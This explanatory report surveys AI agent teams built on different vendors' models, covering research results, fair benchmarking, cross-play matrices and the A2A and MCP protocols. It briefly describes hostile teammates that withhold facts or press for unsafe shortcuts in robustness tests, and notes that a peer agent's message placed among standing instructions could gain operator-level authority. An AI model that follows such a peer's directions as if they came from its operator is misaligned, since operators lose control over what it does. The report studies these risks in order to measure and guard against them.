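# Combining AI agents from different vendors in one system: coordination, performance and robustness

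## What it means for agents from different vendors to work together

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on one task by dividing it up, passing results to each other or checking each other's answers. Many systems run every agent on the same language model. Others combine models from different companies. For example, a model from OpenAI might plan a program, one from Anthropic write the code and one from Google test it. Researchers have tried such combinations in programming, medical diagnosis, mathematics and route planning, and the results vary widely between combinations.

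### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its knowledge ends up in billions of numerical weights. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the expert systems of the 1980s, where an engineer could add a fact to a list and trace how a conclusion followed from it. A fact typed into a language model's instructions lasts only for that session. An agent's information about its partners therefore comes from its model's training and the text it is currently processing.

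An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness. The model only returns text. The harness supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, saving a note or sending a message. When something happens, such as a message arriving, the harness passes it to the model. If the model responds by requesting a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent goes idle when the model makes no further requests.

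For *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to build a harness for whole teams of agents. Each agent has its own model, role, tools, starting tasks, conversation and list of agents it can contact. Agents can't see each other's reasoning and communicate only through messages and files in a shared folder. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which a lead agent creates teammates, writes to them through a mailbox and tracks who owns each job on a shared task board.

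A design like this could use a different company's model for each agent, but vendors write harnesses for their own models first. The harness from Srinivasan and colleagues worked natively only with Anthropic's software kit, and their teams of one manager and eight coders always ran on a single Anthropic model.

### Same-model, mixed-model and mixed-vendor teams

In a same-model team, every agent runs on the same model. A mixed-model team runs on at least two different models. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition in its formal definition. Research papers usually call these two kinds of team "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous". A mixed-vendor team is a mixed-model team whose models come from at least two companies.

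A team of agents can mix models without mixing vendors. Google, for example, sells access to a family of models called Gemini and publishes a separate family, Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. A team of one Gemini agent and one Gemma agent is mixed-model but not mixed-vendor, because Google made both models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) counts a team of one Gemini and two Gemma models among its heterogeneous teams, along with a team of three Gemma models of different sizes. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) tests the narrower case of mixed vendors by comparing all-OpenAI, all-Gemini and all-Claude teams with a team that combines the three.

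The word "heterogeneous" also doesn't distinguish differences in vendor from differences in ability. If a large model from one company is paired with a tiny one from another, a bad result could come from either difference.

### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

A team that combines models from different vendors may also combine different kinds of model. To take two older examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, is a chat model trained to answer a user directly, while DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

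Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems*, put the two in one system. The system wrote programs to find low-cost routes for a fleet of vehicles, under constraints such as load limits and delivery times. One model, the executor, wrote and repaired the code. Another handled memory, summarizing earlier attempts as lessons for the executor. The researchers tried every assignment of R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to the two roles. The table gives the percentage of 48 problem types for which the code ran and produced a feasible solution.

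| Executor | R1 as memory | GPT-4o as memory | Qwen3-max as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 37.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 52.1 | 60.4 | 45.8 |

R1 writing code with GPT-4o as memory did best, ahead of both all-R1 and all-GPT-4o. Swapping their roles lowered the score to 45.8%. Mixing models did not always help, since R1 with Qwen3-max as memory did worse than either model paired with itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that R1 deliberates too much to manage memory well. Their results only partly support this, because R1 was a better memory than GPT-4o when GPT-4o wrote the code. The margins are also small, with the best mix ahead of all-R1 by five problems across 48 problem types.

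Both models have since been superseded. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, the interface through which other programs call a model (OpenAI, 2026). DeepSeek released its V4 models in April and announced that its old model names, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`, would stop working after three months (DeepSeek, 2026). Until then, both names led to the same new model, V4-Flash. With the full release of V4-Pro, DeepSeek let developers set the reasoning effort of either V4 model to low, high or maximum (DeepSeek, 2026). Developers can now often change a setting on one product where they once had to choose between two.

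### Why operators mix vendors

The operator, who builds and runs the system, may want the best model for each job. *X-MAS* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on five jobs that agents do in teams (answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating) across five subjects, and no model was best at every job in every subject. Among the chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was best at revising medical answers, and a small Qwen model was best at revising code. Both led by less than two points, so these figures support mixing models only modestly. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found a larger gain on one benchmark. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7, a model from a Chinese company, reached 76.2%, against 68.2% for the best same-model team.

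Operators also hope that models with different training will catch each other's errors. Ye and colleagues argue that if a model has a basic fact wrong, more copies of the same model are unlikely to correct the error.

Using a smaller model from another vendor for some agents can also cut costs. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compares two versions of a three-agent search system. One ran every agent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other kept Qwen only for the agent that checked the work and used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the other two. The second version performed about as well, and its API bill was 41.8% lower. The saving came from the Llama model's smaller size, so a small Qwen model might have saved as much.

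### Three levels of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of separately made parts to work together. For agents it has three levels, each of which depends on the one before. First, messages arrive and the receiving software can parse them. Second, the agents understand the messages the same way. Third, the team performs well. Suppose a planner running on one vendor's model asks a coder running on another's to change a warehouse program so that robots avoid the cell (2, 5) on the floor map.

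At the level of delivery, the handover can fail before the message reaches the coder's model. For example, the planner's harness sends a record with the job under the heading "instructions", but the coder's harness looks for the heading "task" and rejects the record. Common protocols and shared interfaces are meant to prevent this. DeepSeek's V4 models, for instance, accept requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that language-model agents can also translate between formats. That would make delivery the easiest level to repair, provided the message reaches a model that can translate it. Delivery failures are also easy to notice, because the work stops.

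A failure of understanding is harder to notice. The record arrives, but the coder reads the planner's (2, 5), meaning row 2, column 5, as column 2, row 5. The coder then writes a program that runs without error but blocks the wrong cell. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical case. Two agents received copies of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden, and had to agree on every move. One agent gave coordinates as row and column without specifying the order, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch.

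Both of those agents ran on xAI's grok-3 model. Agents from the same vendor can therefore misunderstand each other, so a misunderstanding in a mixed-vendor team is not necessarily caused by the mix of vendors. Bădică and colleagues attribute the problem to natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous. Older agent systems used formal languages partly to avoid such misreadings.

Even with the coordinates settled, the team can perform badly. The planner may ask for a redesign that the coder's model cannot carry out, or the two may exchange so many messages that one agent would have finished sooner alone. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. They classed GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 as strong and two very small Qwen and Llama models as weak, then compared pairs. A strong model paired with a weak one scored lower than two weak models on all three tasks: 45.0% against 52.0% on school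 mathematics, 36.5% against 40.0% on short programming tasks, and 65.0% against 69.3% on vehicle routing. Two strong models scored about 80% on each.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to weak models that ignore or misread complex guidance, so some of it may belong to the level of understanding. They also sorted the models by ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of vendors themselves. The handover from planner to coder was also unreliable in *What are you talking about*, where a "designer" agent and a "programmer" agent were asked to build a small mathematical game in C. The study tested 12 pairings drawn from seven open models, including R1, and conversation between the two agents did not reliably lead to correct code.

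### One operator or separate developers

How much anyone can do about these failures depends on who controls the agents. An operator who chooses all the models can test the exact team before it does any real work. *TeamBench* (2026), for example, used one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and tested all 27 ways of assigning them to three roles (planner, executor and verifier) on 25 tasks, allowing the same model to fill more than one role. An operator who finds the coordinate mix-up can fix it by adding a line to both agents' instructions.

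Coordination is harder when separate developers build the agents and the agents meet without joint preparation, as when one firm's purchasing agent deals with another firm's sales agent. Neither developer can rewrite the other's instructions. Davidson and colleagues doubt that protocols alone can solve this, since nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation or force every party to follow it. Researchers call coordination without joint preparation zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which developers may agree beforehand on general principles, but their agents cannot talk or adapt to each other before they are tested together.

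Two kinds of test match these situations: self-play, in which an agent works with a copy of itself, and cross-play, in which independently produced agents work with each other. A good self-play score can be misleading because copies may share a convention, meaning an arbitrary rule for reading signals or dividing work. Hayler and colleagues used a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and its partner has to guess the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to signal a cat, which worked well with a copy of itself. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the guesser, it took the light to mean a dog, a mismatch that Gemini's self-play results could not have revealed.

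Cross-play does not always make performance collapse. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams made up only of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. The evidence is preliminary, and the models differed in strength as well as in vendor.

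### Three kinds of robustness

A robust team keeps working when conditions turn against it, and for mixed-vendor teams three sorts of trouble need separate tests.

*Robustness to an unfamiliar partner* means that an agent does about as well with an independently produced partner as with a copy of itself. It matters most when agents from different developers work together, and cross-play measures it.

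*Robustness to shared mistakes* means that the team can still reach the right answer when several members are wrong in the same way. Mixing vendors may help, but models from different companies can still fail on the same question. In the clinical diagnosis study, OpenAI's model was sometimes right while Gemini and Claude agreed on a wrong answer, and the majority prevailed. On one dataset, these losses cancelled out the mixed team's gains on other cases.

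*Robustness to a faulty, hostile or missing member* is how well a team performs when one agent gives bad work, pushes the others towards harm or drops out. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models, including current ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked in a small team with a scripted teammate, and the researchers counted only tasks that the model could solve alone. Scores were 20 to 47 points lower when the scripted teammate caused a problem, such as withholding a key fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut, than when it behaved well. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tests 13 models on a related task, in which the model in charge has to question unreliable colleagues.

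A team can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. A planner and a coder from different vendors may well make different mistakes, but the pair stops working when either vendor's service fails. A vendor can also remove a team member deliberately. For example, any system that relied on the name `deepseek-reasoner` had until 24 July 2026 to find a replacement.

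## How to test whether a mixed team does better

A mixed-vendor team can outscore a single agent simply because it makes more model calls, or because one of its members is very strong. Neither is a reason to mix vendors. A fair test has to rule out both explanations, which takes five steps:

1. Fix the task, the harness and the budget.
2. Run each model alone, with the whole budget that a team would have, and keep the best result.
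3. Run a same-model team for each model.
4. Run the mixed team, rotating the models through the roles.
5. Report how uncertain each difference is.

A harness written for one vendor's models can give that vendor's team an advantage. A neutral harness reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the same instructions may suit one model better than another.

The test needs the single agent because adding agents can make results worse. In the experiment behind Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together did worse than one alone. The test also needs the same-model teams because a model's ability poorly predicts how it does in a group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% with identical instructions.

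Rotation matters because the same models can be assigned to roles in different ways. Three models can fill three roles, one each, in six ways, and the choice can matter a great deal, as it did for R1 and GPT-4o in the vehicle-routing experiment. The average over all arrangements shows whether mixing these models helps in general. The best arrangement is the one to use, but its score is inflated if it was picked and measured on the same tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, simulated a search through 20 team designs, none of which had a real advantage. A test that ignored the search falsely certified a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a test that accounted for it. It is safer to pick the arrangement on one set of tasks and measure it on another.

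### Giving both sides the same budget

An equal budget can mean several things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record for each system: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. No two systems will match on all six resources, so the tester should declare which ones count before seeing any results. For a mixed-vendor team, money is often the most sensible measure, because vendors charge different prices and divide text into tokens differently.

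The team and the baseline don't need exactly equal budgets. The tester can credit the team with a gain if it beats a baseline that had at least as much of the chosen resource, and can rule out a gain if a baseline with no more of the resource did as well or better. The result is inconclusive if the team beats a baseline that had less or loses to one that had more.

A strong and simple baseline is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The number of attempts should reflect what the team spends. For a debate in which *K* agents answer over *T* rounds and read each other's latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the equivalent number of attempts as

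k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, with the question making up the rest. The first term covers the agents' own turns, and the second covers the messages they read. With three agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the result is 6 + 3 = 9. The fair opponent for this three-agent debate is therefore nine attempts by one model.

Comparing a team with repeated attempts instead of a single answer can reverse the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed 14 comparisons from a 2025 study of debate by Choi, Zhu and Li. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation. Across the studies in the audit that reported both baselines, teams beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but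 in 53 of those they did not beat repeated attempts. Most of the nine audited studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so that proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and teams of agents the same total number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but 100 tokens are too few for either to reason usefully.

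They also found that a budget setting can misrepresent how much reasoning a model does. In a single call, the visible reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 models leveled off well below the requested amount. A team with the same nominal budget produced more reasoning because it made several calls. In a mixed-vendor test, the same setting may lead to different amounts of work from each vendor's model, so the tester should record what each model actually used.

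Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. If *C* is everything a single agent can see, *M* the messages agents derive from it and *Y* the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing the context in messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models overlook details in long or noisy contexts, which gives teams an opening. Mixing vendors may give them another, because a second model can bring knowledge from its training that is neither in the context nor in the first model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise lists models that make different errors as a possible source of gains, though the audit did not establish that such gains occur.

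If a mixed team wins, the tester can help explain why by adding another baseline in which the same models answer separately and vote. If the vote does as well as the team, the benefit came from having different models and not from their conversation.

### One result, several verdicts

The following figures are invented. Three same-model teams, A, B and C, attempt the same 100 tasks and solve 70, 60 and 50. A mixed team of the three models, in an arrangement chosen beforehand, solves 64. The best single agent solves 68 at the same cost as a team.

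| Baseline | Tasks solved | Mixed team's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Worst same-model team (C) | 50 | +14 |
| Average same-model team | 60 | +4 |
| Best single agent at equal cost | 68 | −4 |
| Best same-model team (A) | 70 | −6 |

The mixed team did beat the average same-model team by four points, which might interest an operator who has to choose a vendor without testing any of them. An operator who has these results should use team A, or the single agent if its simplicity is worth solving two fewer tasks in 100. The budget matters just as much, because the mixed team would have appeared to beat the single agent if that agent had been limited to one short attempt and solved only 61 tasks.

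Even the loss to team A is uncertain. Both teams attempted the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose team A alone solved 18 and the mixed team alone solved 12. A paired bootstrap draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the teams. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences would run from a loss of about 17 points for the mixed team to a gain of about 5. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the range would narrow to a loss of roughly 3 to 9 points, and the tester could be fairly confident that team A was better.

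### When extra agents stop helping

The largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams in this report is Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, team design and benchmark. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more. They kept the instructions and tools the same throughout. Nearly all the teams used copies of the same model, so the study is mainly about whether to use a team at all.

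Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), describes four team designs. In an independent team, agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a manager that assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team has both a manager and direct messages between workers. The table compares the single agent's average score on each benchmark with the best team design's score.

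| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |

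Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that more agents are unlikely to help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. WorkBench is a small exception. A score below that threshold doesn't guarantee a gain, since centralized teams did 19% worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench. The structure of the task also matters. Financial questions divide into parts such as company filings and news, which agents can research in parallel. The task in PlanCraft, crafting an item in Minecraft, is a short sequence of steps, and the teams spent much of their effort on messages about it.

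The first four benchmarks had suggested a threshold near 45%, so the two coding benchmarks served as a test of it. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and some of the gains were tiny. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, solved three Terminal-Bench tasks alone and four with the best of the four team designs.

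The statistical case is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They fitted an equation that predicts performance from properties of the model, the task and the team, and they call the threshold its most robust result, citing *p* = 0.004. But that p-value is for the single-agent score itself, whose positive coefficient means that performance tends to be higher overall where a model does well alone. The threshold depends on a different term, which describes how the effect of adding agents changes with the single-agent score. That term was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The published paper describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which fits the evidence better.

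The study's other well-known finding is that teams amplify errors, by a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These factors are estimates, based on logs of the agents' work, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of wrong answers, since single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and no team could fail even twice as often. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often.

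In the published version, Kim and colleagues report that error amplification does more harm where the single agent is already strong, and this effect passes the stricter statistical test (*p* = 0.030). But the analysis uses one amplification factor per team design for all benchmarks, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between the designs.

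Single agents and teams were matched only on reasoning tokens, averaging about 4,800 per task. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams' losses are more convincing than their gains, because they did worse at PlanCraft despite the extra turns, while their improvement on financial analysis may be partly due to those turns.

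The main experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models will score above 45% on more tasks. The rule depends on the single agent's score on the operator's own task, which the second step of the test measures.

### Reading a matrix of cross-play scores

An operator with a fixed team can stop at the five steps. Developers whose agents will meet unfamiliar partners also need to know how each agent does with every other. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as

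J(i,j) = ½ E[J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2)]

Inside the brackets, *J* is the pair's score in one arrangement of roles. *E* is the average over repeated runs, which is needed because agents can behave differently each time. Averaging the two arrangements keeps an agent from looking good only because it had the easier role.

In a matrix of these scores, each agent has a row and a column. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and every other cell holds a cross-play score. The formula gives the following percentages for the vehicle-routing results.

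| | R1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-max | 47.9 | 54.2 | 45.8 |

A tester should compare each cross-play score with the two self-play scores of the same models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-max did better together (54.2%) than either did with itself (37.5% and 45.8%), which suggests that they complement each other. R1 and Qwen3-max scored between their two self-play results. R1 and GPT-4o scored above both of their self-play results, but beat all-R1 by only one problem type in 48. Swapping their roles also had a large effect that the average doesn't show, so a tester should publish the score for each arrangement alongside the matrix.

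An agent whose whole row is low, including its self-play score, is probably weak at the task. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere suggest that the agents are capable but rely on incompatible conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example with agents that learned by trial and error. Two players each chose one of ten levers without communicating and scored only if they chose the same one. Nine levers were worth 1 point and the tenth was worth 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settled on one of the nine and scored a perfect 1.0 with their training partners but failed completely with agents from other training runs. The 0.9 lever was the better choice with a stranger because it was the only one that stood out.

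Hayler and colleagues asked models from five companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to write programs that play cooperative games. These programs also scored higher in self-play than in cross-play. Averaging the whole matrix would obscure that gap, so self-play and cross-play need separate averages.

### Separating vendor from ability

A cross-play score between two vendors' models may be low because one model is weaker, rather than because the vendors differ. In that case, an operator can replace the weaker model with a stronger one from any company.

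Comparisons between vendors can mislead in the same way. On the finance tasks, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams improved on single agents by 70% with OpenAI's models, 128% with Anthropic's and 164% with Google's. OpenAI's relative gain was the smallest partly because its single agents scored higher to begin with, at 46.5% against 28.0% for each of the others. In percentage points the gains were 32.5, 35.6 and 46.0, so OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level.

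*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses only OpenAI models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex), so differences between its teams can reflect the models' ability but not their vendor. Isolating the vendor's effect requires varying the vendor while holding ability constant.

A suitable control would use pairs of different models with similar ability, some from the same vendor and some from different vendors. Comparing the same-vendor pairs with same-model teams would show the effect of mixing models, and comparing them with the cross-vendor pairs would show what crossing vendors adds. Each group should contain several pairs, since any one pair may be unusual, and every pair should also be tested with its roles swapped.

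The tester has to match the models' ability on the task itself. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all score 75 on a general index of model intelligence, but working alone on BrowseComp-Plus, they scored 45%, 36% and 34%. The two Gemini models would make a good same-vendor pair, but GPT-5.2 is too strong on this task to be their cross-vendor counterpart. Another company's model that scores about 35% would be a better choice.

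If a vendor doesn't sell two different models of nearly equal ability, the tester can match the gap in ability instead. For example, if the same-vendor pair combines a model that scores 60% alone with one that scores 40%, the cross-vendor pair should also combine models with those scores, with the stronger model in the same role. The tester can't learn from either version of the control why vendors differ. Hayler and colleagues note that a provider may optimize its models to work with copies of themselves, for instance as helpers within one harness. Such training could make same-model teams look strong for a reason unrelated to ability at the task.

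Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus. On average, the seven centralized teams scored 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, while the six decentralized teams scored 2 points above them. These results depend on uncertain baselines. For example, a team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 managing Sonnet 4.5 scored 42%. A table in the preprint implies that the all-Sonnet-4.5 team scored 43%, but a chart shows 32%, so the mixed team either narrowly lost or won by ten points.

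Only one of the 13 teams mixed models from different vendors. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed GPT-5 workers, and the team scored 17%. In the same table, an all-Gemini-2.5-Pro team scored 37% and an all-GPT-5 team 34%, so a difference in ability hardly explains the drop. But the score was about as low (18%) when Gemini 2.5 Pro managed the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the problem may be how it manages any model other than itself. The study did not test GPT-5 managing Gemini workers, which would have helped show whether the problem was mixing vendors or how Gemini 2.5 Pro manages other models.

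## Connecting agents built on different vendors' models

A planner on one vendor's model and a coder on another's need a way to exchange work. If one operator runs both agents in the same harness, the harness can pass text from one model to the other. Agents in separate systems need a protocol, a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of their messages. The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools such as a database or a program that runs tests, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give a task to another.

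### One task from planner to coder

Suppose again that a planner on vendor A's model wants a coder on vendor B's model to keep warehouse robots out of the cell (2, 5). The planner's software first fetches the coder's Agent Card, a file that normally sits at a fixed address on the coder's website. The card lists the coder's skills, the login method, the addresses where the coder accepts work, and the protocol versions it uses there. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the planner's software goes down the list of addresses and uses the first one it supports.

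A2A standardizes the card's fields but does not check that their contents are true. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to those fields, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". The card can name the organization that provides the agent, but it has no field for the underlying model. A planner searching for a second opinion from another vendor's model can't tell which model an agent uses unless the provider mentions it in the description.

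To delegate the job, the planner sends a message whose parts can hold text, files, links or structured data. The coder's software returns either a direct answer or a task with its own ID. The task can be in progress, waiting for input or authorization, or finished. A finished task is either completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The planner can check on the task at intervals, keep a connection open for updates or register an address for notifications.

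By default, the planner's call waits until the task finishes or needs input, which Ghumare considers the most likely cause of timeouts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes this default in one place, but in another it requires the same call to return immediately. Developers should therefore set the `return_immediately` field explicitly. A2A also leaves the wording of the job to the planner and does not require it to specify whether the 2 in (2, 5) is a row or a column.

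The coder now has to run the warehouse program's tests, using a tool on an MCP server. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the coder's harness asks the server for its tools and receives each tool's name, description and schema, which is a formal list of the fields the tool expects and their types. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the server the tool's name and arguments. MCP covers only the exchange between harness and server. Vendor B determines how its model receives the list and requests a tool, so the harness has to translate between vendor B's format and MCP's. The planner sees none of this, because A2A gives it no access to the coder's tools, memory or model.

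A July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as an open floor map, now returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. If the coder passes the job to a third agent without the identifier, that agent can't continue with the same map.

The coder returns the program as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. Agents don't have to store every message, and a planner that loses its connection can miss some, so critical information, such as a warning that two tests still fail, belongs in the artifact. A status of "completed" only means that the coder's software has marked the task as finished.

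Both protocols also standardize errors. If the coder gives a tool a date in the wrong format, MCP lets the tool return an explanation that the model can use to try again. A call to a nonexistent tool produces a different kind of error, which a model is less likely to recover from. A2A has named errors for problems such as an unsupported version or content type. But if the coder blocks the wrong cell, neither protocol reports an error, because every message was valid.

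The protocols also don't guarantee that a retried request runs only once. If the connection breaks after the coder receives a job and the planner sends it again, the coder may do the work twice, because A2A makes duplicate detection optional. MCP carries a similar risk, because a harness that loses its connection during a tool call has to make the call again as a new request. That is harmless if the call runs a test, but it could place the same order twice.

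### Who governs the protocols

As of late 2026, both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) announced A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. The foundation had 247 member organizations that month (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

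A group called the Core Maintainers decides which MCP proposals to accept. In November, the project announced a schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Features marked for removal stay in the specification for at least twelve months.

Two systems can use different versions of the same protocol. MCP's official TypeScript software still uses the 2025 version unless a developer chooses the new one, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. An A2A request that doesn't specify a version counts as version 0.3, although version 1.0 has been out since March 2026. Official software can also depart from the specification. An independent A2A library's *Changelog* (2026) records a setting for a non-standard message format that the official JavaScript and Python software used.

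In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine protocols and expect several to survive, used in layers. They doubt that any one protocol can be the most versatile, the cheapest to run and the easiest to adopt.

### Differences beneath the protocols

A harness that follows both protocols still has to handle each vendor's own interface. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, for example, the arguments of a tool call arrive as a string that the harness has to decode, while in Anthropic's Messages format they arrive as a structured object. Code written for one format will fail on the other unless something translates between them. The harness may also have to rename tools. MCP allows dots in a name, as in `admin.tools.list`, so if a vendor's interface forbids them, the harness has to change the name and restore the original when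 the model calls the tool. If two MCP servers both offer a tool called `search`, the harness should add a different prefix to each name.

Message roles, the labels that identify who is speaking, don't match either. A2A has two roles, "user" for the agent that sends the request and "agent" for the one that answers. Model interfaces usually have a separate place for the operator's standing instructions, so the harness has to decide whether to put the planner's message there or send it to the coder as a user message. The planner's text could gain as much authority as the operator's if it is placed among the standing instructions. It has less authority as a user message, though models from different vendors may differ in how much weight they give it.

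Many vendors let developers force a model's output to match a schema, a feature called structured output. MCP's similarly named `structuredContent` field holds what a tool returns, not the model's output. Since July, MCP schemas can use any keyword in the current JSON Schema standard. A vendor's structured output may support only some of these keywords, in which case the harness has to simplify the schema and check the omitted rules itself.

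The planner's record of the job may also be too long for the coder's model, in which case the harness has to cut or summarize it. Because vendors divide text into tokens differently, a record that fits one model's limit may exceed another's even when the advertised limits are equal.

Vendor B's model may refuse a job that vendor A's model treats as harmless. A2A has a "rejected" status for this, but the coder's harness has to detect the refusal and set the status. Otherwise, the harness can return the refusal as the output of a completed task.

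Reasoning text is the hardest thing to pass on, because some vendors return only a summary of it or an encrypted copy that only their own service can use. The coder then receives the planner's conclusions but not the calculations and checks behind them.

### What changes when the model is swapped

Operators often tune a prompt on one model and reuse it with another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested this with prompts for chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs of models, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that reused prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when models judged whether one text follows from another.

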